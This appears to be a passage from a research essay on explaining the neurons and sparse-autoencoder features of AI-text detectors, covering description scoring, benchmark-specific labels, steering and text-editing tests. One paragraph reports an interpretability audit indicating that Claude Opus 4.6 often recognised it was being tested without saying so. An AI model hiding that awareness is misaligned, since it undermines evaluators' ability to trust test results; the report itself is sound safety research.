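A polysemantic neuron causes a different problem. Suppose half of a neuron's active snippets contain long words and the other half contain bulleted lists. Given the description "long words", a careful model would answer "4" for the first half and "0" for everything else, for a score of only 0.29. The description "long words or bulleted lists" would raise the score to 0.71. But Paulo and colleagues instruct the model writing the description not to list possible interpretations, and 20 words leave little room for a neuron with five unrelated uses. A low score can therefore mean that the neuron has no describable pattern or that it has several. One could distinguish these cases by grouping the active snippets by similarity, describing each group separately, and scoring the descriptions together.

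How often this is necessary is now in dispute. *I Can See Everything*, by the blogger thezvi, discusses work by Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, who also worked on the 2023 OpenAI study. Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's range) have one main function, often with small related offshoots. If this is right, one description for each pole would often be enough. But the claim concerns large, modern models and allows for other uses at low activations, so it may not apply to BERT.

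### Neurons with one value per text

The BERT neurons that Blicharz and Grunwald selected are much harder to describe this way. Each is a coordinate of the CLS vector and has one value for the whole text, so there are no active tokens to mark. The model would have to read ten texts of up to 512 tokens and work out which of their many shared properties matters, instead of reading ten snippets of about 41 tokens with the relevant ones marked.

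A hidden-state coordinate is almost never exactly zero, so there would also be no bin of inactive texts. The bins would have to run from the lowest values to the highest, and the description would have to cover both ends. As with the correlations, comparing high and low values within each combination of genre and label would be fairer.

A researcher could still produce marks indirectly by deleting each word in turn and recording how much the neuron's value changes. A long text would take several hundred runs of BERT, but BERT is small enough to make this practical for 60 neurons.

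Even neurons with a value for every token are hard to describe. Paulo and colleagues compared SAE features with neurons in Gemma 2 9B, counting only the 32 most active neurons on each token so that the neurons were as sparse as the features. The neurons had a median fuzzing score of 0.62, compared with 0.76 for the features in the larger of two SAEs and 0.51 for descriptions assigned at random.

### How many features have a usable description

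Dugan and colleagues counted the features that passed each threshold across the four layers:

| Data | SAE version | Score above 0 | Above 0.7 | Above 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLING | Base SAE | 65,512 | 33,624 | 9,355 |
| COLING | Fine-tuned SAE | 66,245 | 43,480 | 13,051 |
| COLING | Detector SAE | 29,489 | 16,893 | 2,983 |
| Peer reviews | Base SAE | 65,153 | 22,332 | 5,544 |
| Peer reviews | Fine-tuned SAE | 64,997 | 39,231 | 7,967 |
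| Peer reviews | Detector SAE | 17,518 | 11,451 | 1,903 |

The figure of 66,245 must be a mistake, because only 65,536 features exist. For the base SAE on COLING, about half of all features pass 0.7 and one in seven passes 0.85. The detector SAE has far fewer describable features, but it also has far fewer features with any positive score. Many of its features probably activate too rarely for anyone to describe.

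The classifiers use only a small share of these features. On COLING, the classifier built on the base SAE gives a non-zero weight to 201 features when all those with a positive score are available, and to 189 when only those scoring above 0.7 are. About 100 of them are active in a typical text either way, so the filter makes the list of reasons easier to understand but not shorter.

On the COLING test texts, the filter lowers the F1 score of the base SAE's classifier but not that of the fine-tuned SAE's. The base SAE's classifier loses more when the cut-off is set to flag 5% of human texts. It then catches 61.3% of machine texts, down 20.5 percentage points from its share without the filter. One likely reason for the difference between the SAEs is that training on the detection texts gave the fine-tuned SAE more features with good descriptions, so its classifier could replace the features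 the filter removed. On RAID, the base SAE's classifier loses 7.8 percentage points with the filter, and the fine-tuned SAE's loses 1.1.

Filtering also affects which kinds of reasons remain. A 41-token snippet can show a telltale word or an odd bracket, but not that all the paragraphs in an essay are the same length. Paulo and colleagues likewise expect their method to miss features that depend on longer passages. If a detector has such features, they will tend to get poor descriptions and fail the threshold. The remaining explanations will then be mostly about words and punctuation, even if the structure of the whole text was a better sign of machine writing.

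### Exploring features and testing guesses

Researchers can also inspect features directly with SAEfarer, a viewing tool for text classifiers built by Kerrigan and colleagues. It shows the passages that activate a feature, how the classifier's predictions vary with the activation, and how many of the activating texts fall into each combination of true and predicted class. Users can rank features by any of these combinations. For a detector, they could list the features whose activating texts are most often human-written but labeled "AI", a sensible place to start looking for the causes of false accusations. The ranking shows only a correlation, and it treats weak and strong activations alike.

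Kerrigan and colleagues demonstrated the tool on a BERT model that sorts news articles into four topics, not on an AI-text detector. Five PhD students who tried it found the rankings helpful but often wanted to see whole articles. When they copied a snippet into the box for testing their own text, the feature could respond differently than it had in the article, because its activation also depends on the surrounding words. Automatic descriptions based on short snippets have the same problem.

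Dugan and colleagues built a viewer that explains individual verdicts from their own detectors. The user pastes in a text and sees the features that contributed most in each direction, with their descriptions, scores and contributions to the logit. The viewer also highlights the tokens that activated each feature, so a student could check whether a reason such as "transitions used to summarize or conclude a text" fits the highlighted words. The user can raise the minimum score if the descriptions seem unreliable.

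Language models can do some of this exploration too. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026), an AI agent proposes a description for a feature of gemma-2-2b, tests it against the SAE's real activations and refines it, keeping a record of the descriptions it rejects. This process resembles the revision with counterexamples that helped GPT-4 in 2023. It could help with the example of "important", because the agent can write a sentence that uses the word without giving advice and check whether the feature responds.

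### Translating activations into text

The methods so far describe a feature or neuron by comparing many texts. More recently, researchers have trained language models to describe a single hidden state. In December 2025, Anthropic presented Activation Oracles, language models trained to answer questions about their own activations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of the model they want to study. One copy learns to turn a hidden state into a written explanation, and the other learns to reconstruct the hidden state from that explanation as closely as possible. An SAE works on the same principle but uses a list of features instead of written text.

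This training does not directly require the text to be accurate or even readable, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the explanations became more informative as training continued. They also used other methods to check findings from an audit of the language model Claude Opus 4.6. The explanations indicated that the model sometimes recognised a test without mentioning it. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, the explanations indicated that the model recognised a test in more than 5% of cases in 10 of 16 evaluations, although it rarely mentioned this in most of them.

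Such a method might suit the CLS vector, because the method doesn't need to mark individual tokens. But BERT wasn't built to write paragraphs, so other language models that learn to read BERT's hidden states would have to replace the two copies. As with an SAE, a good reconstruction could still leave out what the probe uses, so the same check on the logits would be necessary. The explanation also covers the whole hidden state, so to learn about one neuron, a researcher would have to compare explanations for texts where the neuron's value is high with those for otherwise similar texts where it is low.

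A detector based on gemma-2-2b would be an easier place to start, since that model can already write. There seems to be no published attempt to apply either method to an AI-text detector. Anthropic's interest is in monitoring its models. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says the company's interpretability team has shifted from its long-term aim of fully understanding how networks work to research that could help with safety within about 6 to 18 months. The team has found translating activations into text promising, but doesn't yet consider such tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. For the same reason, a university shouldn't use a translated hidden state as evidence against a student, though a researcher could use it to find properties worth testing.

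## Why a label from one benchmark can be wrong

Two descriptions that make the same predictions for all the texts used for scoring get the same simulation score, even if their predictions differ for every other text. For example, one feature in a peer-review detector by Dugan and colleagues has the description "the word 'thorough'", which scored 0.89 on texts that were all reviews of conference papers. If the feature responds to "thorough" only when someone is judging another person's work, and not in "a thorough wash", testing the description on more reviews wouldn't show this.

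### One neuron, four collections of text

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that a label from one benchmark can be badly wrong. They used the same version of BERT as Blicharz and Grunwald, also without fine-tuning, and likewise treated each coordinate of the CLS vector as a neuron, but they studied only the last layer. They ran 624,712 sentences through the model: 164,246 questions from Quora, 58,645 Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, 203,736 random pieces of Wikipedia, and 198,085 sentences from online novels. Then they looked at the ten sentences in each collection that activated a neuron most strongly.

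A description of neuron 221 based on its top sentences from any one of three datasets would have been clear but would have failed on the other two. The top sentences from Quora included questions about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. Those from the question-answering dataset included sentences that began with a date and reported an event, such as a British pilot ramming a German bomber. In those from the novels, characters took a document out of a briefcase or a walkie-talkie out of a coat.

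To find out how common this is, Bolukbasi and colleagues judged sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set held top sentences or a random draw. Two people judged each set.

| Ten sentences | Sets | Both saw a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
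| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

So the patterns were not just imagined, but each neuron had 2.5 different ones on average across the four collections. Random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of all 768 coordinates, produced patterns as often as neurons did. A clear theme in a neuron's top sentences is therefore no evidence that the neuron is a natural unit to describe.

### Where the patterns come from

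This happens partly because each collection occupies its own region of the space of hidden states. A linear classifier could identify with high accuracy which collection a sentence came from. Within each region, similar sentences lie close together, so when one sentence has a high activation, others like it tend to appear near the top of the list too.

Ranking places by latitude has the same effect. The northernmost villages in Italy are Alpine and mostly German-speaking, while those in the United Kingdom are on the islands of Shetland. Each list has an obvious theme, but the ranking measures only how far north a place is.

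Bolukbasi and colleagues tested this explanation by checking whether a neuron's top sentences were as close to one another as to their nearest neighbours in the whole collection. On a scale from 0 to 1, this similarity averaged 0.026 for sets with a pattern and 0.010 for sets without one. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but both averages are so low that clustering may be only part of the explanation. Unusual sentences also contribute. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was among the top ten sentences for 56 of the 768 neurons, and the most unusual 1% of Quora sentences filled 48% of all top-ten places. But the illusion persisted when Bolukbasi and colleagues left out the most unusual 10%.

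The annotators also introduced error. One reported 1.6 patterns per set and another 0.56, so some of the reported patterns were probably imagined.

Some directions in BERT keep their meaning across collections. For each neuron, Bolukbasi and colleagues divided the sentences into five equal groups by activation and checked whether each of 915 common tokens became steadily more or less frequent from the lowest group to the highest. In any one collection, 23 to 30% of neuron-token pairs showed such a trend, compared with 1.7% by chance. They call a pattern that holds in only one collection a dataset-level concept and one that holds everywhere a global concept. Only 1.6% of pairs had a steady trend in the same direction in all four collections. That is about one in seventeen of the pairs found in a typical single collection, although noise can easily interrupt a real trend for a rare token.

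Blicharz and Grunwald's correlations are less prone to this problem than a list of top sentences, because they use thousands of texts with activations of all sizes. But a correlation between a neuron and word length in RAID could still be specific to that dataset, and it would have to be tested on other collections to show whether it holds more widely.

### Conflicting labels for two detector features

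SAE features can have the same problem. Kuznetsov and colleagues found that two features in layer 16 of gemma-2-2b, 3608 and 4645, helped detect machine text across many domains and generators. They associate the first with excessive complexity and the second with assertive claims. The website Neuronpedia, which publishes SAE features with automatically generated labels, describes them quite differently.

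| Feature | Kuznetsov and colleagues, from steering | Kuznetsov and colleagues, from reading texts | Neuronpedia's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3608 | Complex sentences | Numbers, brackets and words that would be normal in science but are out of place | Mathematical expressions and programming syntax; LaTeX mathematics; "proof after blockList" |
| 4645 | Assertive claims | Long, lively stories made of common phrases, with no clear point | Health, especially diabetes; text after ordinal numbers; citations, operators or foreign words |

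Unlike the other labels, the steering labels describe a feature's effect on the model's output. Kuznetsov and colleagues added a feature's direction to gemma-2-2b's hidden states while the model generated text, then asked GPT-4o how the text changed. A feature might activate on brackets and still make sentences more complicated when someone forces it on at every token. A detector uses the feature's activations, so "excessive complexity" could correctly describe the steering experiment but poorly explain the detector's verdict.

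The other labels for feature 3608 are fairly easy to reconcile. In one of the texts with the highest totals, a list of tips for high-school seniors turns into bare numbers with brackets, from "18)" to "90)". Numbers and brackets are also common in mathematics and code. The feature may well respond to similar tokens in both collections. If so, "mathematical expressions" is too narrow and describes only where those tokens usually occur in Neuronpedia's texts.

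Feature 4645 is more puzzling, because diabetes has nothing to do with lively stories, and Neuronpedia's three labels for the feature don't match either. According to its Neuronpedia page, the feature is active on 0.015% of tokens. The page for feature 3608 draws on 36,864 passages of 128 tokens from the Pile, a large public text collection. If the page for 4645 uses the same passages, the feature was active on only about 700 of 4.7 million tokens, and a few medical documents could have produced the diabetes label.

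At that rate, a Pile text of 400 tokens would contain 0.06 active tokens on average, so at least 94% of such texts would contain none. Yet Kuznetsov and colleagues could separate human from machine texts in several domains with a simple cut-off on the feature's total activation. That works only if many texts activate the feature. Unless they and Neuronpedia computed the activations differently, the feature must be far more active on the COLING data than on the Pile. The Pile dates from 2020 and contains hardly any text from modern language models, so a label based on it couldn't describe their style.

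The labels may also describe different ranges of activation. Kuznetsov and colleagues read the texts with the highest total activation, and a long text can reach a high total through many weak activations. Automatic labels are often based on the tokens with the strongest activations. So the labels for 3608 are probably all partial, and no label for 4645 is well enough supported to help explain a verdict. A fair comparison would score every label on both the Pile and COLING, separately for weak and strong activations.

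### How a wrong label gets a perfect score

Dugan and colleagues give the example of a feature that activates on the token "Tom" only when it follows "Hello". If "Tom" always follows "Hello" in the training texts, a language model will probably describe the feature as responding to "Tom", and that description will seem correct when tested on the same texts.

Precision and recall help to locate the mistake. Precision is the share of predicted activations that really occur, and recall is the share of real activations that the description predicts. Suppose a neuron activates on "Tom" only after "Hello", and the benchmark contains 200 Toms, all after "Hello". The description "the token Tom" then has a precision and recall of 100%. In another collection, only 50 of 1,000 Toms follow "Hello". The description still predicts all 50 real activations, so its recall remains 100%, but it also predicts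 950 that don't occur, so its precision falls to 5%.

Testing the description on 10,000 more texts from the benchmark would again give a perfect result. But three random occurrences of "Tom" from the second collection would almost certainly reveal the mistake, because the chance that all three follow "Hello" is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000.

Even a benchmark that contains counterexamples may not reveal that a label is wrong, because random snippets rarely include them, as with "important" used outside advice. If one in 1,000 inactive texts mentions a Tom without "Hello", ten random inactive snippets have about a 1% chance of including one from such a text.

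*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) discusses a real feature of this kind, which activates at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". A description that covered every "stop" scored high with OpenAI's original method, which depends much more on recall than on precision. Gao and colleagues expect the problem to get worse in larger SAEs, whose features are sparser and more specific.

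Measuring precision takes a lot of work because it requires looking for false predictions in ordinary text. If a description applies to one token in 100,000, finding 100 predicted activations means reading about ten million tokens. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced English descriptions with short token patterns that a program can search for, using an improved version of the method in *Neuron to Graph* (2023). The method starts with a passage that activates the feature and finds the shortest ending that still produces at least half of the original activation. It then replaces the remaining tokens one at a time with a meaningless filler to find which ones matter.

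This method should produce the pattern "Hello Tom" for the "Tom" feature, even if the benchmark contains no other Toms, because it creates the missing texts itself. But many features don't follow such simple patterns. Gao and colleagues show one feature whose pattern had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, and another whose pattern had 0.06 and 0.05. In *Neuron to Graph*, the patterns described neurons in a model's first two layers fairly well, but precision and recall generally fell in deeper layers. The earliest layer Dugan and colleagues use is layer 7.

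Dugan and colleagues ran a similar check on their own descriptions. They asked language models to turn some of them into regular expressions, which are search patterns for text, and compared the matches with the real activations. About half of the descriptions were nearly perfect, with an F1 above 99.5, and the others were too broad to varying degrees. This informal check may have understated or overstated how accurate the descriptions are. Some may have failed only because the search pattern was wrong. But search patterns suit descriptions of words and punctuation, which are probably the easiest to get right, and if the texts came from the training data, a feature like "Tom" would have passed.

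### When similar texts don't activate the feature

A label can also fail because the feature itself is unreliable. In sensitivity tests by Tian and colleagues, some features with clear themes often did not activate on new texts that resembled their examples.

Tian and colleagues collected 15 snippets for each feature from two million tokens of text. Ten had the highest activations, and five came from a random draw that favoured stronger activations. The language model GPT-4.1-mini then wrote ten new texts from these snippets. The researchers didn't give it a description of the feature, because in early trials adding one made the new texts less likely to activate the feature. They think some descriptions were too general.

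The results may be too favourable to SAEs. Tian and colleagues excluded features with fewer than 15 examples and those that often stopped responding when the text around the active token was shortened. In the million-feature SAE they studied most closely, 2,061 of 10,000 sampled features remained. They note that this filter may favour simpler features. Among the remaining features, the correlation between sensitivity and the usual score for descriptions was only 0.24, so a good score is weak evidence that a feature will respond to the next suitable text.

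Low sensitivity lowers the precision of a description. If a "watermelon" feature activates on only half of new passages about watermelons, then half of the activations predicted by "watermelon" don't occur. But the test wouldn't show that the description "the token Tom" is too broad. GPT-4.1-mini would be given 15 snippets containing "Hello Tom" and write ten more like them, and the feature would activate on all ten. A model given only the description would be more likely to write about Tom in other contexts, where the feature wouldn't activate.

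### Better tests and what they cost

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing on several datasets, which is now cheap. The research group EleutherAI estimated in July 2024 that having GPT-4o mini check five examples per feature would cost $125 per million features. At that price, checking 50 examples for each of the 201 features in Dugan and colleagues' classifier on the base SAE would cost about 25 cents. Choosing the datasets is harder. A second benchmark built from the same sources or with the same prompts may repeat the coincidence that produced the wrong label. As before, the new texts should match in authorship and genre.

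Precision can be tested directly with near misses, which are texts that fit the description but don't activate the feature. A simple search can find them for "the word thorough", but for "assertive claims" a person or language model has to read each candidate. EleutherAI tried to find near misses through features with similar directions, but considered the method unfinished because it didn't properly account for features that are often active together. If a feature labeled "Tom" activates only when "Tom" follows "Hello", and every "Tom" in the benchmark follows "Hello", searching the benchmark won't find a near miss.

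Language models can write the missing texts. EleutherAI gave a model only a feature's description and asked for ten examples that should activate the feature. For a significant share of 300 descriptions, the examples didn't activate it. Either the descriptions lacked some necessary context or the model wrote poor examples. A model may also overlook some uses of a word, such as by writing only "don't stop" and never "won't stop".

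All of these test texts are machine-written, which is a problem when testing a detector. A feature that responds to machine style in general might activate on every one of them and seem to confirm whatever description the model was given. The same model should therefore also write texts without the described property, and people should write some of the test texts.

Minimal pairs, which are two texts that differ in only one respect, such as "Hello Tom" and "Goodbye Tom", need the fewest texts. They can separate properties that always occur together in the benchmark. The effort is mostly in writing them carefully. The pair above is easy to write, but replacing the long words in an essay with short ones usually makes it less formal too, so the writer also has to produce versions in which only word length or only formality changes.

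### Old generators and new writing

The benchmarks are also old compared with the models people use in 2026. None of the three contains text from a model released after 2024. RAID, which Dugan and colleagues published in 2024, contains text from GPT-2 (2019), GPT-3, ChatGPT, GPT-4 (2023) and LLaMA 2, and from base and chat versions of models from Mistral, MPT and Cohere. COLING covers 41 models, including small ones from the T5 and OPT families. Its newest, such as GPT-4o and Gemma 2, came out in mid-2024. The peer-review benchmark uses GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all from 2024.

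A feature's label often combines two claims, that the feature responds to some property and that this property is a sign of machine writing. While the network stays the same, a correct description of what activates the feature remains correct for text from any source. But the link between the property and authorship can disappear with the next generation of language models.

A neuron that responds to repetition would be a good sign of machine writing for GPT-2, but it would respond less to texts from the chat version of MPT than to human ones. On the repetition measure used in RAID, human texts score 7.6, GPT-2's score 23.9, GPT-4's only 9.4 and MPT's chat model's 5.4. The accuracy of whole detectors also depends on which model wrote the text. In RAID, a version of RoBERTa trained on GPT-2's writing caught 96.3% of that model's texts but only 33.8% of GPT-4's, with the cut-off set to flag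 5% of human texts.

Features can fail on older models as well as newer ones. Kuznetsov and colleagues found that features 3608 and 4645 did worse than random guessing on some of the oldest generators in COLING. They called both features universal, which holds for many of the models in that dataset, but they could not test the claim on later models.

Blicharz and Grunwald's results show that even the choice of neurons depends on the generator. The stable sets for two generators have an average Jaccard index of 0.07. The sets for GPT-2 and MPT, which were not trained to follow instructions, share almost no neurons with the sets for the other four generators, and three of those eight pairs share none. Assistants in 2026 are trained to follow instructions, so labels for neurons selected with GPT-2 or MPT are probably the least useful for judging text from these assistants.

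Some of the signal carries over between model families. When Blicharz and Grunwald selected neurons without using any text from one family, a classifier restricted to those neurons was still correct on 76.3 to 93.7% of that family's texts. But the families come from much the same period, so this doesn't test whether the signal carries over between models released several years apart.

Before using an old label on new writing, a researcher would need to collect recent human and machine texts of the same kinds and check both that the feature still activates on the passages the label describes and that those passages are still more common in machine texts. A "repetition" feature might still activate on repetitive passages even if they are no longer more common in machine texts than in human ones.

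## Testing a description by changing the text or the network

If a feature responds to the word "thorough", deleting that word from a review should lower the feature's activation and move the detector's score by the amount the feature's weight implies. Researchers can test what a feature responds to by making such edits and measuring how the activation and the verdict change. To test the feature's effect, which can be quite different from what it responds to, they can leave the text as it is, change the activation inside the network and observe the output.

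### Removing one property from a text

Dugan and colleagues tested the descriptions of their SAE features by editing texts. They drew 1,000 texts from COLING and 1,000 from the peer reviews, half human-written and half machine-written. For each text, they found the features that contributed to the classifier's score and randomly chose up to 50. They gave the language model gemini-3.1-flash-lite the text and the description of one feature, and asked it to remove that feature while changing nothing else. The test used 16,000 to 40,000 rewrites per classifier.

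They then compared two average changes in the logit for each feature. The first is the change from setting the feature's activation to zero while keeping the text the same. Because the classifier is a weighted sum, this is the feature's weight times its activation. The second is the change from running the rewritten text through the whole system. The two should be equal if the description is right and the rewrite removes only the property described.

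The table shows the results for classifiers that use only features with a description score above 0.7. A shift of 1 means the activation changed by the feature's average activation in the training texts, which is roughly the effect of complete removal. The last column is the rank correlation between the two numbers across features.

| Data | SAE version | Shift in the targeted feature | Average shift in other active features | Both numbers have the same sign | Correlation |
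|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLING | Base SAE | 0.38 | 0.12 | 59.9% | 0.41 |
| COLING | Fine-tuned SAE | 0.37 | 0.14 | 80.8% | 0.54 |
| COLING | Detector SAE | 0.63 | 0.27 | 73.2% | 0.62 |
| Peer reviews | Base SAE | 0.63 | 0.07 | 89.2% | 0.81 |
| Peer reviews | Fine-tuned SAE | 0.55 | 0.12 | 92.4% | 0.80 |
| Peer reviews | Detector SAE | 0.74 | 0.14 | 99.1% | 0.80 |

The correlations were lower when the classifiers could use all features. Overall, they ranged from 0.36 to 0.62 on COLING and from 0.69 to 0.81 on the peer reviews. For one detector of GPT-4o's reviews, the correlation rose with the quality of the descriptions, from 0.78 among the 44 features whose descriptions scored lowest to 0.87 among the 29 whose descriptions scored highest. With so few features, this difference could easily be due to chance.

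One feature of a peer-review detector shows how the test should work. The feature is described as the word "paper" in academic reviews, and it counts towards "human". Setting it to zero raises the logit by 0.219, and rewriting the text had nearly the same effect, raising the logit by 0.229. The rewrites were also precise, shifting the targeted feature's activation by 1.04 and the others by only 0.04 on average.

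The test failed for a COLING feature with the description "punctuation marks like periods and apostrophes". Setting this feature to zero lowers the logit by 0.374, but the rewrites raised the logit by 0.122. The rewrites shifted the feature's activation by only 0.01, which should change the logit by about 0.004. The other active features shifted by 0.22 on average and must have caused nearly all of the change in the logit, so that change is not evidence for or against the description.

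The activation may have shifted only slightly because the full stops and apostrophes were still there after the rewrite, or because they were gone and the feature responds to something else. Counting them in the rewritten texts would settle this. Dugan and colleagues favour the first explanation, since a rewrite that preserves the meaning can rarely do without punctuation. Such features are also hard to remove because the classifier uses only the highest activation in the text. If a text has 30 full stops that activate the feature equally, deleting 29 of them leaves the highest activation unchanged.

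The correlation can also be high when the descriptions are inaccurate. Features that count towards "AI" are active mostly in machine texts, and features that count towards "human" mostly in human ones. Suppose that any rewrite by Gemini makes human reviews look more machine-written and moves the most extreme machine reviews back towards the middle. Whatever description Gemini had received, its rewrites would then raise the logit for "human" features and lower it for "AI" features, just as setting those features to zero does. This could inflate the correlations most on the peer reviews, where the classifiers separate human from machine texts almost perfectly.

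To rule this out, one could compute the correlation separately for human and machine texts, or repeat the test with each feature's description swapped for another's. Dugan and colleagues report neither. The shifts in activation are better evidence for their descriptions. On the peer reviews, the targeted features shifted about five to nine times as much as the other active features, and on COLING two to three times as much. Edits based on wrong descriptions would be unlikely to shift the targeted features so much more than the others.

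### Rewriting the whole text

Dugan and colleagues also tested the descriptions together. They gave a language model information about the features behind each verdict, had it rewrite the machine-written texts, and counted how many verdicts changed to "human". For most of their classifiers, more than half changed within three passes, far more than with general rewriting. They take this as a sign, though not proof, that the lists of features are fairly complete.

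In their main text, Dugan and colleagues report a success rate of 60 to 100% in all conditions, but they note an exception in the appendix. For the peer-review classifier built on the fine-tuned SAE, only 3.4% of verdicts changed after one pass and about 22% after three. They explain that this classifier spreads its evidence over about 150 features, too many for a short list to capture.

Even a success rate of 100% wouldn't prove a list complete, because the rewrite only has to move the score past the cut-off. Suppose the listed features add 3 to a text's logit, unlisted features add 4, and features that count towards "human" subtract 5. The logit is 2, so the verdict is "AI". Removing everything on the list lowers the logit to −1 and changes the verdict, even though the list held less than half the evidence for "AI".

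Such evidence seems to have remained after the rewriting. For the detector SAE on COLING, the AUC fell only from 0.96 to 0.82, so a random machine text still scored higher than a random human text 82% of the time. A better test of completeness would first check that the listed features had become inactive, then compare the drop in each text's logit with the total contribution of those features.

### Steering with feature 1416

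Kuznetsov and colleagues changed activations instead of texts in their steering experiments, which also produced labels for features 3608 and 4645. At every token, they applied the formula

new hidden state = old hidden state + λ × A × d,

where d is the feature's direction, A is its highest activation in a reference dataset, and λ sets the strength, from −4 to 4.

Feature 1416 in layer 16 helps detect machine-written how-to articles. GPT-4o concluded from the steered texts that strong steering leads to philosophical, speculative or metaphorical explanations. But the texts that activate the feature most are scientific documents that lost their formulas in a parsing error. One is an encyclopedia article on a theorem about measurable sets that is missing the names of the sets, with only the surrounding words and punctuation left. In undamaged documents, the feature responds to unusual punctuation.

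Kuznetsov and colleagues reconcile the two descriptions by treating missing symbols as an extreme case of unclear writing. That seems strained, and even the steering description fits loosely. Two outputs at the strongest setting contain invented facts more than philosophy. A prompt about the first person on the Moon produced a story about a Catholic priest who died there, and a prompt about the Atlantic produced the claim that the Mediterranean is the world's largest body of water.

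The steering was also much stronger than the feature's activation in ordinary text. A real document activates the feature on a few tokens, whereas the strongest setting adds four times the feature's highest known activation to every token. Running the steered texts through the unmodified model could help connect the two descriptions. If feature 1416 stays inactive on them, "philosophical explanations" may describe how the feature affects writing but not what activates it.

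Adding to the hidden state does preserve whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. Other researchers, including Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, edit the feature activations and replace the hidden state with the SAE's reconstruction, which discards that part. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, explains that this mixes the effect of the edit with the effect of the loss.

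The earlier example with two neurons shows the difference. For a token with both long words and quoted speech, the long-word feature contributed 1.65 to the logit and the error term contributed −0.28, for a total of 1.37. Subtracting the long-word feature from the original state lowers the logit by 1.65. Replacing the original state with a reconstruction that has the feature switched off also removes the error term, so the logit falls by only 1.37. The survey recommends further controls, such as edits of the same size elsewhere and replacement values that occur in real text.

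### Removing neurons that respond to literary prose

In *Atomic Literary Styling*, Enkhbayar tested whether neurons that respond to literary text also help to produce it. After finding feed-forward neurons in GPT-2 Medium that separate Melville's story "Bartleby, the Scrivener" from an imitation by GPT-4, Enkhbayar set the strongest ones to zero while GPT-2 was writing. A style score based on short words, sentence length and commas then changed as follows:

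| Neurons removed from layer 21 | Change in the style score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 13.4% worse |
| 2 | Almost none |
| 5 | 8.0% worse |
| 10 | 10.8% better |
| 20 | 14.0% better |
| 50 | 25.7% better |

Enkhbayar concludes that neurons that respond to good prose can interfere with writing it. This is possible, but the evidence is weak. Removing neurons from several layers at once made the style worse in all three combinations tested, by 1.8 to 20.7%. GPT-2 also chooses words partly at random, which could explain some of the variation in the results. Enkhbayar ranked neurons by how much their responses to the two kinds of text differed, in either direction, so some of the 50 may respond more to the imitation than to Melville.

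In another experiment, Enkhbayar amplified neurons that prefer Melville, and the style also moved towards Melville's. The average word shortened from 5.24 to 4.62 letters, while sentences became longer and had more commas. If both removing and amplifying such neurons can improve a style measure, part of the effect may come from disturbing the network in general. Removing random neurons would have tested this, but Enkhbayar reports no such control.

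The study has other limits, most of which Enkhbayar acknowledges. It covers one story and one small model, and the score is a crude measure of literary quality. The paper also gives two values for the strongest neuron's separation of the two texts, 3.12 standard deviations in a table and 1.4 in the abstract. With the lower value, that neuron's correlation with authorship would be about 0.57 instead of the 0.84 calculated earlier.

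### Why two descriptions can both be right

It isn't surprising that a unit's triggers and its effects can differ, because they depend on separate weights. A feed-forward neuron computes its activation with one set of weights and adds the result to the hidden state with another:

activation = σ(w_in × x + b)

contribution to the hidden state = activation × w_out.

Training can combine any pattern in w_in with any direction in w_out. In the earlier Nobel Prize example, "Nobel Peace" describes the neuron's input and "Prize" describes its output. An SAE feature likewise has separate encoder and decoder weights.

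*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a feature that can't be adequately described by only what activates it or only how it affects the model's output. The feature is active mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, and it makes words about war more likely. Together, these facts suggest that it helps the model write phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

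They compared the two kinds of description for a sample of SAE features from gemma-2-2b. The descriptions were similar for 41% of the features and complementary for 23%, as with trade wars. For another 23%, the output description was a more general version of the input description, and for the remaining 13% the two had no clear relation. The comparison included only features whose input and output descriptions had both passed tests, so disagreements may be more common among features in general.

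A feature's position in the network also matters. Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from each layer of two Gemma 2 models and identified the words each feature's direction promotes most directly. An input score measured how often the feature's strongest activations fell on those words, and an output score measured how much more likely the words became when the researchers amplified the feature. Features in the first half of the network tended to have high input scores and almost no measurable effect on the output. Features in the last third tended to have low input scores and high output scores. Few features scored high on both.

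One feature in layer 8 was active on the word "primary". When Arad and colleagues amplified it strongly, the model mostly repeated "school", as if continuing from "primary". A feature in layer 22 never had its strongest activations on "hair", but when it was amplified moderately, the model wrote a coherent sentence about a girl's hair. Features in the layers between these two groups tended to score low on both measures. Feature 1416 is one of these, in layer 16, about three-fifths of the way through gemma-2-2b, so it is less surprising that neither description of it is very neat.

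Some features have an effect on the output that is simple to describe, but no obvious pattern in their inputs. Paulo and colleagues found one that promotes words about reputation. Such features could be a problem for Dugan and colleagues' filter, especially in layer 22 of the base model. The method describes a feature from the tokens on which it is active, so it would miss that those tokens are just places where a certain word is likely to come next. If the describing model were also given the promoted words, some features that now fail the filter might pass. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that combining the two kinds of evidence usually produced better descriptions than either alone.

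As with feature 3608, however, the input description matters more for explaining a verdict. If feature 1416 counted against an author, the explanation should cite the odd punctuation or missing symbols that activated it. Telling the author to write less philosophically would be bad advice.

### Swapping values to test a description

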